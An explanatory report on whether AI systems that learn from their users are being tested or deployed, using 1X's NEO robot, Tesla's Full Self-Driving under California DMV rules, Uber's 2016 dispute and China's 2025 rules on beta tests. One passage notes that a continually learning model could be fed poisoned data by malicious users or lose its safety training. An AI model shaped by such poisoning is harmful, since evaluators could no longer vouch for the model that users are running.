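# When deployment counts as testing for AI systems that learn in use

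## Testing, deployment and the ways a system learns from its users

An AI system learns in use when data from its ordinary operation goes into training that changes its later behaviour. One example is NEO, a humanoid home robot for which the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders in October 2025. If the robot has not yet learned a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. The company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes this as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". Early buyers pay $20,000 and, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, must agree to let company staff in virtual-reality headsets see into the house through the robot. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, July 2026) reported that the first robots would reach American homes at the end of 2026 and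 that human operators would steer them at first.

A customer pays for a robot to fold laundry, and the robot, which is still in development, learns from the session. This raises the question of whether the household is using a product or helping to test one.

Testing means operating a system to find out how it performs or to develop it further. Deployment means making a system available for ordinary use by people outside the team that builds it. Because testing is defined by its purpose and deployment by who uses the system, the same robot can be in testing and deployment at the same time. Many laws nevertheless treat the two as separate stages with separate duties.

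### Why laws separate testing from deployment

Nobody can fully establish that a new drug or self-driving car is safe without trying it around people, which might hurt them. Legislators have mostly handled this by splitting a product's life into two stages. In the first, a firm may operate an unproven product only under supervision and around a limited number of people. Depending on the field, the firm may need a permit, participants' informed consent or a trained operator at the controls, and it may have to report what went wrong to an authority. If the firm then presents good enough evidence, it may sell the product widely.

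Medical devices follow this order closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its glossary of AI terms that testing produces evidence of performance "before the system is deployed or marketed". The glossary has no legal force, but the FDA's review procedure does. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, describes that procedure. A manufacturer files a marketing application before it first distributes a device, and the data it must supply depend on the risk. A later change can require another review if it brings a new risk of significant harm or significantly affects what the software does clinically.

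The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data once their systems are in use. But according to Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, the US standards institute NIST found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in operation.

Whether a firm is testing or deploying affects how quickly it learns and what it must prove. Suppose a home robot has a fault that appears, on average, once in 100,000 hours of operation. A test fleet of 20 robots working eight hours a day needs 625 days to log that many hours. Ten thousand customers who each run the robot for an hour a day log them in ten days, in real kitchens, and they pay the firm for the machine. But a firm that deploys must have its proof of safety ready beforehand, and it cannot easily excuse a failure by calling the robot a prototype. A firm that is testing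 doesn't need finished proof, but it has to work with small numbers, complete paperwork and learn slowly.

A company whose customers supply its training data has a reason to call its system a product when the issue is how many people may have it, and a beta or preview when the issue is whether it should work properly yet.

The rules for testing and the rules for deployment protect people in different ways. People who take part in a test usually know it and can leave. Customers get no such notice, because someone is supposed to have proved the product safe before it reached them. If a firm sells a system that is still under development, its customers may not be told that they are part of a test, and the system may not have been proved safe.

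Testing before sale works best when the product sold is identical to the one tested. The FDA acknowledged in 2019 that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies", meaning software that keeps changing after sale.

### Four arrangements of learning in use

In the same paper, the FDA split adaptation into two stages. In "learning", the algorithm determines how to change its behaviour, for example from new cases added to its training data. In "updating", the new version goes into use. The time between the two stages is a fair measure of how closely training and use are connected. It can be months, hours or zero, and in some systems the update never happens.

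A locked system that sends no data back to its maker is at the "never" end. Its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, stay fixed until the maker issues a new version, and customers contribute nothing to that version. The FDA glossary also requires a locked model to give the same output each time it receives the same input. A typical chatbot doesn't meet that requirement even when nobody is training it, because it picks its words partly at random, so fixed parameters are the more useful criterion.

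An evaluator who tested a locked system a month ago still knows how it responds, but she knows less about the results it is getting. For example, suppose a program catches 90% of the patients who have a disease and correctly clears 95% of those who do not. Two-thirds of its alarms are right in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, but only 27% are right where one in fifty has it, even though the program's parameters are the same. The FDA calls such a shift in the incoming data "data drift". Users also adapt to a system's outputs and find uses for it that nobody tested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example of this problem.

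More commonly, the maker collects data from use and trains a later version on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle for the large chatbots as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A version does not learn from users while it is serving them, but the company may gather their feedback, train a new version with it, evaluate that version and swap it in. Fleet learning applies the same cycle to machines that customers own. The maker trains one shared model on data from all the machines and sends the result back to all of them. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory specialists, uses the term "global change" when every copy in use carries an identical model. NEO appears to work this way, since its abilities are supposed to grow with each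 software update.

After a month, what the evaluator knows depends on whether the model has been updated. If it has not, she is in the same position as with the locked system. If version 2 has replaced version 1, her report accurately describes a model that is no longer in use. How much of the report applies to version 2 depends on how far the training changed the model, which she cannot tell from the version number. But version 2 is also fixed, so she can test it. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends repeating the evaluation of high-risk systems after model updates, data refreshes, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or a shift in the user population. She may have trouble finding out that an update has happened, though. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative admits that there is little transparency about how often models that run on a company's own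 servers change.

A system can also be retrained so often that each version lasts only hours. Wilf-Townsend (2025) reported in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the coding assistant Cursor updates Tab, its suggestion model, multiple times a day. At three updates a day, a month brings 90 new versions. An automated set of tests that finishes in an hour can check every version, but if a team of experts needs two weeks to probe one, that version is 42 updates old by the time they finish. Someone who evaluated version 1 still knows the starting point and, if the firm discloses the procedure, which data go into each update, what the training rewards, and which checks a version has to pass before release. That knowledge is useful, but she would need to test a sample of recent versions to know whether the procedure is working as intended.

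When the interval shrinks to nothing, the parameters change while the system runs. Simple systems of this kind are old, such as a spam filter that adjusts the weight of each word whenever its owner marks a message as junk. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have mostly not worked this way. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, wrote in December 2025 that no lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Six months later, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still described language models as largely static. The obstacle it names is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Medicine has also been cautious. When the FDA finished its guidance on planned changes to AI devices in late 2024, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that all the AI devices on the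 market were locked.

An AI system that learns in use may have no fixed version for evaluators to test, because its state may change with each interaction. If each copy learns separately from its owner, there will be at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend points out, and a test of one copy is weak evidence about another. Evaluators still know the starting state, the rule by which the system learns and any limits its designers built around it. If the developer saves checkpoints, meaning copies of the parameters at particular moments, evaluators can also test those. But they can't assume that a system that behaved safely when tested will still do so a month later. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* raises the possibilities that malicious users have fed the model poisoned data or that it has lost its safety training by accident.

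The four arrangements are ranked by how quickly a test of the product stops applying to what people are using, not by danger. A spam filter with hard limits on how far each weight can move is easier to vouch for after a month than a locked chatbot whose users have found new uses for it. The FDA's 2019 description of adaptive software also assumed that the maker would validate changes through a defined process, possibly an automated one.

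### Memory and document retrieval

NEO also has a memory. According to Jang and colleagues, it can recall past conversations and adapt its responses over time. This is not learning in the sense that matters here. A model with parameters *θ* responds to an input *x* with *f<sub>θ</sub>(x)*. Training changes *θ*, while a memory feature stores notes about the user and adds them to *x* the next time. Document retrieval also adds to *x*, using text from a file or a search result.

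If a model has picked up harmful material from a stored document, someone can delete the document. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has put into the parameters. Retraining a shared model also changes it for everyone, whereas one owner's notes ordinarily affect only that owner's conversations.

A model with a year of notes about its user can behave quite differently from the same model with none, and an evaluator who tested it with an empty memory has not seen the difference. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* lists changes to the prompt template, the standing text that a developer wraps around each request, among the reasons to evaluate again, although editing a template involves no training. A law that applied only when a model's parameters changed would miss these cases.

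### Learning from users' reactions

Where a system does train on live use, the method is often reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Imagine a program that suggests lines of code. It produces a suggestion *y* for a situation *x*. The programmer accepts or rejects it, and the firm's software turns that reaction into a number *r*, the reward signal: say +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. In the simplest version of the method, training then adjusts the parameters by

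*θ* ← *θ* + *α r* ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *x*),

where *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that suggestion and *α* sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the direction in parameter space that makes the suggestion more probable. A positive reward pushes the model that way and a negative one pushes it back. After many thousands of such steps the firm has a new checkpoint.

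Developers train language models with a form of reinforcement learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, the developer recruits people to compare pairs of answers before release, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and trains the language model on the second model's scores. In online reinforcement learning, users' reactions to the released product replace the recruits' comparisons.

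A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes choose an action whose result it cannot yet predict, because repeating its best-known action would teach it nothing about the alternatives. The FDA glossary calls this exploration. The glossary's example is a system that recommends treatment plans for chronic illness and improves from each patient's response. Each exploratory recommendation is a small experiment on the patient who receives it. A locked product can also be wrong, but it does not try out options on its users to learn from the results.

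### Trying out a change on real users

Firms can find out in several ways how a new version performs in the world, and any of these ways works on a locked system, which does not learn from use. Whether a product is tested on its users is therefore a separate question from whether it learns from them.

In an A/B test, the firm randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. Detecting a small difference takes many users. If 30% of 1,000 users accept the old program's suggestions and 33% of another 1,000 accept the new one's, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be luck. With 100,000 users in each group, the same gap is more than 14 times its standard error. A firm that wants to measure small differences therefore runs the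 test on its customers rather than on volunteers in a lab. Such experiments can also act as a safeguard. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), on an AI agent inside electronic health records, treats controlled experimentation as a gate that an engineering change must pass before deployment.

A staged release goes to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing breaks. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but it exposes the first group to faults that later users never encounter. The stages can be geographic. 1X plans to deliver mainly in the United States before expanding to other markets from 2027, although shipping and sales may explain that order just as well as caution.

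A beta release gives an unfinished version of a product to people outside the firm, who are supposed to know that it is unfinished. The term applies both to a trial with fifty invited volunteers who can contact the engineers directly and to a feature that every customer can switch on after tapping a notice.

In silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the new model receives the same live inputs as the current one, but its outputs go only into a log. Engineers then compare what it would have done with what happened. Outputs that nobody acts on can't harm users, though the firm still collects their data. But nobody reacts to the new model either, so engineers can learn from the log that a driving system would have braked, but not how the car behind would have responded.

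### What to ask of each case

Since "test" and "product" can both describe the same system, people who disagree about a particular system have to look at what happened. Five questions cover most of what matters, and NEO is the first example.

1. What was the purpose? Often there are two. 1X's order page puts both into one sentence, with an expert who will help the robot "learn new abilities and get the job done". A rule must then settle whether any developmental purpose makes the activity a test, or only the main one.

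2. Did the system change? The answer should cover whether the parameters changed, how soon after the data came in, and whether anyone checked the result before it reached users. 1X promises new abilities with software updates.

3. Who bore the risk? The buyer is the obvious answer and frequently an incomplete one. A humanoid robot shares the house with children and visitors, as a car shares the road with people who never bought it.

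4. Did they agree, and to what? NEO's early buyers accept remote viewing as a condition of purchase. A guest signs nothing. Consent to a camera is also a different thing from consent to being near a machine that is still learning.

5. Who decided whether it was a test, and by what criterion? It could be a regulator, a court, an ethics board or the firm, and it could happen before anyone is exposed or long afterwards. In NEO's launch announcement the firm took the first turn. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, said there that humanoids had been science fiction and then research, and that with this launch they "become a product".

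## Tesla's driver assistance software on California roads

Tesla sells a driver assistance option called Full Self-Driving (FSD). When it is on, the car steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, but the driver has to watch the road and take over at once if something goes wrong. Tesla gave an unfinished version, which it called a beta, to a small group of customers in October 2020. Recordings from customers' cars help to train the next version, so customers help develop the software as they drive, much as a NEO owner does when a 1X employee guides the robot through the laundry.

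California has had a law on testing self-driving cars since 2012. To test one on public roads, a company needs a permit, insurance and trained drivers, and it has to report what goes wrong. Tesla has not run its customers' Full Self-Driving (FSD) trips under those rules, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has not required it to. The disagreement is over whether a car counts as autonomous if a human still has to watch it.

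### How customers' cars help to train FSD

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained fleet learning to investors in April 2019 with the example of a car cutting in. Human drivers can often predict this, and Tesla wanted a neural network that could too. Its engineers sent customers' cars a trigger, a condition that makes a car save and upload a short recording. In this case, the condition was that another vehicle had moved from a neighbouring lane into the Tesla's lane.

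The recordings then needed labels, the correct answers from which a network learns. Tesla could label cut-ins automatically. Each clip ended with a cut-in, so software could go back a few seconds and mark the vehicle that cut in as one about to move over. People had to produce other labels. Karpathy gave the example of a network that treated a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate object. Engineers collected similar pictures from the fleet, and staff labelled each car and its bicycle as one object.

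Tesla trained the cut-in network on its own computers and sent it to customers' cars in shadow mode, where it made predictions but did not control the car. When it missed a cut-in, or predicted one that did not happen, the car uploaded the clip and engineers added it to the training data. After several rounds, they let the network influence the driving, and customers received that version in a software update.

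At a computer vision conference in June 2021, Karpathy described one such project, a network that estimates the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone. His team had written 221 triggers. One fired when the camera and the radar gave conflicting readings, another when an object flickered in and out of detection. Seven rounds of shadow mode produced a million clips of about ten seconds each, with six billion labelled objects. Software did most of the labelling, which was easier than the task of the network in the car because the software could use the whole clip, including what happened next.

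Tesla has since changed what the network learns. Beginning with version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a single network turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. It learns largely by imitating clips of people driving, so a customer who never switches FSD on can still contribute training data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already told the investors in 2019 that customers train the network whether or not the car's driver assistance is on.

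Shadow mode poses little risk because the software isn't controlling the car. But it can't show how other drivers would react to a new version, so Tesla eventually has to let that version drive, with somebody in the driver's seat to correct it. Other developers in California employ people to do this, while Tesla relies on customers who use their own cars and pay for the software.

### California's definitions and permits

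The statute, section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, applies to technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The legislature left most of the detail to the California DMV, which has just rewritten its rules. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department opened its proposal for comment in April 2025 and revised the text in December 2025 and January 2026. It adopted the final version on April 28, 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that by mid-August the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed.

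The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing as the operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads by a firm's "employees, contractors, or designees" for the purpose of "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the automated driving system can do. Whether driving counts as testing therefore depends on who drives and why. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets neither condition for deployment, which it defines as all driving of such vehicles on the state's roads "outside of a testing program authorized by the department".

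This leaves no gap between testing and deployment, so a firm that tests an autonomous vehicle without permission is, by definition, deploying it without permission. A firm avoids both sets of duties only if its vehicle is not autonomous.

To decide whether a car needs a permit, the DMV uses a scale from the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the human must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the software does all the driving under certain conditions, and the human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software needs no human to take over within its conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere. The DMV requires permits only for Levels 3 to 5, so a company can put any number of Level 2 cars on the road without one.

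A manufacturer has to take the permits in order. The requirements for ordinary cars are as follows; heavy trucks need ten times the miles.

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Trained test driver in the driver's seat | Driver's seat may be empty; remote staff must answer emergency services within 30 seconds | Level 3: a user who takes over when needed. Levels 4 and 5: the seat may be empty |
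| Test miles on public roads beforehand | None | 50,000 with a test driver | Level 3: 50,000 with a test driver. Driverless cars: another 50,000 without one |
| May the firm charge passengers? | No | No | Yes, subject to separate permits for passenger services |
| Regular reports, besides crashes | Monthly: miles, hard braking, and system failures that made the driver take over | Monthly: miles, hard braking, and cars stranded in a traffic lane | Quarterly: miles, plus system failures at Level 3 or stranded cars at Levels 4 and 5 |

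Each test driver in the first column is known to the DMV by name and needs an individual permit, three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point and ten years without a drink-driving conviction. The manufacturer must train its drivers, partly through lessons behind the wheel with someone experienced with that system. It must also have $5 million in cover for injuries and damage, and must have tested the vehicle under controlled conditions before testing it on public roads.

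The 2026 rules introduce the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must supply a description of one for every kind of permit, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. For deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the manufacturer's testing supports the claim. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, notes that nobody has defined "unreasonable risk", which gives officials a lot of discretion.

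The California DMV also changed what testing companies must report. Until 2026, they had to report every disengagement, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode. The DMV concluded that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since a cautious test driver who takes over early makes the software look worse. The new reports cover only failures in which the system could no longer do its part of the driving reliably. This is a sensible change for comparing companies, but it gives manufacturers more say over what gets reported, since they have to decide whether a driver took over because of a failure or out of caution.

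The California DMV lists seven changes for which a firm with a deployment permit must apply again, including a higher SAE level, new kinds of road, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher and different operating hours. Before applying, the firm has to update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. Retraining the software isn't on the list. A robotaxi company can therefore generally replace the network driving its cars without new approval if the cars keep to the same roads, speeds and hours, although it would need approval to start an hour earlier in the morning.

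The DMV requires manufacturers to promise updates when they are needed for safety, and a privately owned autonomous car may not drive itself until it has the updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. After an incident, the department can demand information, including the software version. The FDA lets makers of medical software describe future retraining in advance, but the DMV doesn't ask manufacturers to do this, and most of its control over a retrained model comes after something has gone wrong.

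### Uber's cars in San Francisco, 2016

Almost any self-driving car looks like Level 2 while a safety driver is supervising it, and Uber tried to use this as a legal defence. On December 14, 2016, it began carrying passengers around San Francisco in Volvos fitted with its self-driving equipment, with an employee at the wheel and no testing permit. That same day, the DMV told Uber to stop.

Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, refused. He argued that the cars could not drive without a person monitoring them, so they had no "autonomous technology" as the statute defined it. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, an older and simpler driver assistance system for which California required no permit. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber took them to Arizona, and it obtained a California permit in March 2017.

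Levandowski's reading fits the words of the statute but conflicts with the rest of the law. The legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, and those rules would apply to nobody if a human monitor were enough to take a car out of the law. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, criticised Uber at the time and returned to the point in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), where he argued that the category of testing with a driver "cannot be a null set".

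In 2016 Smith did not think the same argument clearly applied to Tesla. Both companies had a human supervising and collected data to improve their systems. But Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla did not. Uber also put its cars on the road to develop the technology, while people drove Teslas mainly to get somewhere.

### Smith's case against Tesla

By 2021 Tesla was using the term "full self-driving", and Smith changed his mind. His argument has four premises, connected by a reading of the statute.

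The first premise is that Tesla is developing an automated driving system. Smith distinguishes the level of automation a developer hopes its system will reach from the level at which it can be trusted today. He agrees with Tesla that FSD works as driver assistance for now, because it needs an attentive human. But Tesla announces a higher goal by calling it "Full Self-Driving." The argument fails without this premise, because an ordinary lane-keeping system also needs a human to watch it, and no one thinks its owner is a test driver.

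Smith's second premise is that Tesla's development includes trying out beta versions on public roads. Tesla called them betas, and Musk had written that it released them because it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA" (quality assurance). The beta label alone is weak evidence of testing, since Google kept it on Gmail for five years, by which time it meant almost nothing. Musk's explanation is stronger evidence because it gives testing as the reason for putting the software in customers' hands, and purpose is half of California's definition.

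Third, Smith says that Tesla does some of this testing through selected customers. The statute allows test drivers to be employees, contractors or "other persons designated by the manufacturer". In March 2021, according to a DMV memo of a call with the company, the programme had 824 vehicles, of which 753 belonged to employees and 71 to other people. That looks much like a test team. In autumn 2021, Tesla began admitting customers whose driving its software scored highly enough, which at least resembles a qualification.

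The fourth premise is that Tesla tells these people to do what a test driver does. Its instructions warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. The legislature describes a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the vehicle and can take over in an emergency. Tesla's instructions closely match that description, but so would those of any careful manufacturer of driver assistance.

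The statute also uses the word "capability," so if FSD can't drive without supervision, it would seem to fall outside the law whatever Tesla hopes for. Smith answers that a system in development arguably has the capability to drive unsupervised, just not safely. He compares this to children who can drive a car but perhaps not safely, though he admits the analogy is imperfect.

Taken alone, this argument would also cover a ten-year-old car with lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which can drive itself badly for a while but which the legislature expressly excluded. Such a car differs from a robotaxi prototype because nobody built it to operate without a driver. The argument therefore depends on intended capability. FSD was in testing if California should judge a system by what its maker is trying to build. Judging it by what the released version can safely do would make Tesla right,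 but it would also make Uber right, and the DMV had already rejected Uber's position.

### The reading that Tesla and the DMV preferred

In letters to the DMV at the end of 2020, Tesla's lawyers replied that FSD's feature for driving on city streets was Level 2 and that they expected the final release to be Level 2 as well. On this account, the feature was an unfinished driver assistance product, not an automated driving system in development, and Tesla would seek the proper permits if it ever built something more.

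This is a better argument than Uber's because it addresses Smith's point about intention. But Musk was telling the public something else. When DMV officials asked about his predictions in the March 2021 call, Tesla's head of Autopilot software told them that the predictions did not match engineering reality, according to the officials' memo. The DMV accepted the engineers' account and treated FSD as Level 2.

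FSD fits both an exclusion and a definition in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the version that took effect in April of that year. The article excluded driver assistance systems that cannot keep driving without a person's "constant control or active monitoring". The same section defined an autonomous test vehicle as one whose technology does the driving but "requires a human test driver or a remote operator to continuously supervise" it. If "cannot" means "cannot safely, today", the exclusion removes every vehicle that the definition covers.

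The two provisions are compatible only if the DMV considers what the developer is aiming for. SAE's standard also considers the developer's aim. Smith quotes its statement that it is "incorrect to classify" an automated system as driver assistance merely because someone has to supervise it during road tests. He concedes that the edition then in the DMV's rules lacked this sentence, though later editions included it. In April 2022 the DMV adopted the April 2021 edition, which includes it.

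Smith had the stronger argument on the legal principle, but Tesla's lawyers had told the DMV in writing what the company planned, and a regulator can't easily find that a company intends to build something it says it isn't building. That excuse has been weaker since June 2025, when Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars running a version of FSD with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Tesla can still answer that the version it sells to customers is a separate product that will always need a driver, but the training data for both versions come from the same fleet.

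In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position, citing recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts. The review did not lead the DMV to require Tesla to run FSD under a testing permit.

The 2026 rules are closer to Smith's view. The California DMV now describes an autonomous vehicle as one that is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, officials may use any relevant information, such as the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media stories. In principle, they could now weigh Musk's public statements against his lawyers' letters.

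The new text doesn't settle the matter, though, because the sentence just before it still refers to a vehicle that "is capable of operating" without a person's control or monitoring. Tesla could argue that its cars must meet that condition as well. That reading would leave the words about design goals with almost no effect and bring back the problem that Uber raised, so the DMV has good reason to reject it. It is unclear whether the DMV will do so against Tesla, and the decision would affect not only the definition but also the millions of cars that already have the software.

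### The marketing case

In July 2022 the California DMV filed two accusations against Tesla over its advertising, one against its licence to make cars in the state and the other against its licence to sell them. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to statements on Tesla's website, including one that the system was designed to complete trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat.

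That sentence from Tesla is nearly the same as Smith's first premise, and it is strong evidence that Tesla was developing an automated driving system. The DMV instead used it to show that Tesla was misleading buyers, because the cars on sale could not do what it described.

There is less of a contradiction here than it seems, because the California DMV could win without deciding whether Tesla was testing. Its current rule forbids a manufacturer to advertise a vehicle as autonomous unless the vehicle meets the definition and the manufacturer holds a deployment permit. The rule also covers wording that would "likely induce a reasonably prudent person to believe a vehicle is autonomous". Tesla has no deployment permit, so the advertising would break this rule whether FSD is driver assistance or an autonomous system in development.

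An administrative judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found the marketing misleading. She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension would begin.

By then Tesla had dropped "beta" from the software's name, which had been "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" since the spring of 2024. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that the agency would not suspend Tesla's licence. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) links to a story about the decision, headlined "Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing".

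The new name describes the software more accurately to buyers, but it doesn't inform or protect a cyclist in the next lane. Nor does it change how Tesla trains the software or who supervises it. It slightly helps Tesla's legal position, because "supervised" implies a finished product that needs a driver, whereas "beta" implied an unfinished one. Chinese regulators, by contrast, moved against the practice itself in 2025, targeting public beta tests of driver assistance.

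### What Tesla had to report

Tesla doesn't have to send the DMV any of the regular reports in the table above, because its system is Level 2. It does report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Manufacturers must also report many minor crashes if they involve automated systems at Levels 3 to 5.

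In its first summary, in June 2022, NHTSA counted 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. These counts don't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA also had no figures for the miles driven with each system on, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. In the public data, Tesla's descriptions of its crashes and the software versions involved are mostly blacked out as confidential. The software changes every few weeks, and without this information an outsider can't tell whether a fault belonged to a version that Tesla has since replaced.

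NHTSA's other main tool is the recall. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in the United States because the FSD beta could break speed limits or cross intersections unlawfully, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. The remedy was a software update. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD on. So the federal government has treated FSD as a product on the market that may have a defect, even while Tesla called it a beta.

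If California had classified the same trips as testing, Tesla would have had to file disengagement reports until 2026 and monthly figures for miles, hard braking and system failures after that. The public could then have compared the number of crashes with the miles driven. Tesla has held a DMV permit for testing with a driver for years, but it reported only 12.2 autonomous miles under that permit in 2019 and none from 2020 through 2025, although it said in September 2022 that the beta had grown from 2,000 drivers to 160,000 in a year.

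If each of those 160,000 drivers had used FSD for one mile, together they would have driven more than the 100,000 miles that, according to Covington, a light vehicle needs before driverless deployment in California. But miles count only if the company drives them under a testing permit. Because Tesla kept its customers outside the testing rules, it avoided the duties those rules impose but could not count their miles toward that requirement. This arrangement makes sense if a company values data from its customers more than a permit to remove the driver.

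Tesla could have brought its first 71 outside testers into the permit system without much trouble, but doing the same for 160,000 customers would have been close to impossible. Although the fees would have been small, about $800,000 at the 2026 rate of $50 for each additional ten vehicles and twenty drivers, Tesla would have had to train every customer, check each one's record and get each a permit from the DMV. Arguing that so many customers can't all be "designees" wouldn't help. If they aren't designees and the car is autonomous, their trips are deployment, which requires a permit that is much harder to get.

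A finding that FSD was autonomous would probably have ended the customer beta in California or shrunk it to a few hundred people, which may explain some of the DMV's reluctance. Defenders of the decision can add that drivers were already free to use other Level 2 systems under the same supervision, and that stopping the beta would have slowed improvements to software people were already using. It is hard to tell from the official numbers whether the beta made the roads safer or more dangerous, in large part because of how FSD was classified.

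### Tesla's permits in 2026

Tesla entered 2026 with the DMV's permit for testing with a driver, but without the permits for driverless testing or deployment. Even so, it runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the driver's seat supervising FSD. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates passenger services and has its own permits for autonomous ones. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reported on December 6, 2026 that Tesla was on none of the commission's lists for autonomous services and was working under an ordinary charter permit, the kind that limousine companies hold. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the commission did grant Tesla a charter permit in March 2025.

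The classification makes the most immediate difference to fares. A firm testing an autonomous vehicle in California may not charge members of the public for a ride. Tesla may charge its passengers, and does, because the state considers its employee to be driving a car with driver assistance. To remove that employee from the car, Tesla will need permits from both the commission and the DMV, and the DMV will first require 50,000 miles driven by trained test drivers under Tesla's testing permit.

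## China's 2025 stop to public beta tests of driver assistance

Carmakers in China sell the same kind of Level 2 driver assistance as Tesla and keep changing it through remote updates. California's testing rules do not cover cars at that level. Chinese regulators accepted the Level 2 classification but regulated the updates.

China stopped public beta tests of driver assistance in a notice dated February 25, 2025. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves car models, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees recalls, issued the notice. News reports often tied the new rules to a fatal crash, but the crash happened a month after the notice. According to the agencies' published explanation, officials had studied the subject since 2023 and released a draft for comment in August 2024.

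The crash happened in Anhui province on March 29. *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars* (Li, 2025) reports that a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver assistance on when it detected an obstacle and prompted the driver to take over. Xiaomi's data show that the driver did so immediately, but the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and burst into flames. All three people in it died. Xalq Qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector*, citing the car news site CnEVPost, says the system handed over control about two seconds before the collision. On April 16, MIIT called carmakers to a meeting about the February notice.

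### What the notice requires

MIIT approves each car model based on a list of its main technical parameters. The notice adds entries to that list. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, these include entries for driving assistance, parking assistance and the way the car communicates with its driver. The steps a carmaker must take before sending an update depend largely on whether the update changes anything on the list.

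| Update | Carmaker's duty |
|---|---|
| Leaves the main technical parameters as they were | File the update with the agencies, then send it |
| Changes a main technical parameter | Obtain a product change permit and file the update, then send it |
| Affects automated driving functions (Level 3 or higher) | Obtain a permit under the rules for approving vehicles |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall procedure and stop making and selling the defective cars at once. If the fix changes a parameter, obtain a change permit before resuming production |

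Filing is not approval. A carmaker whose update belongs in the first row can send it as soon as the filing is complete.

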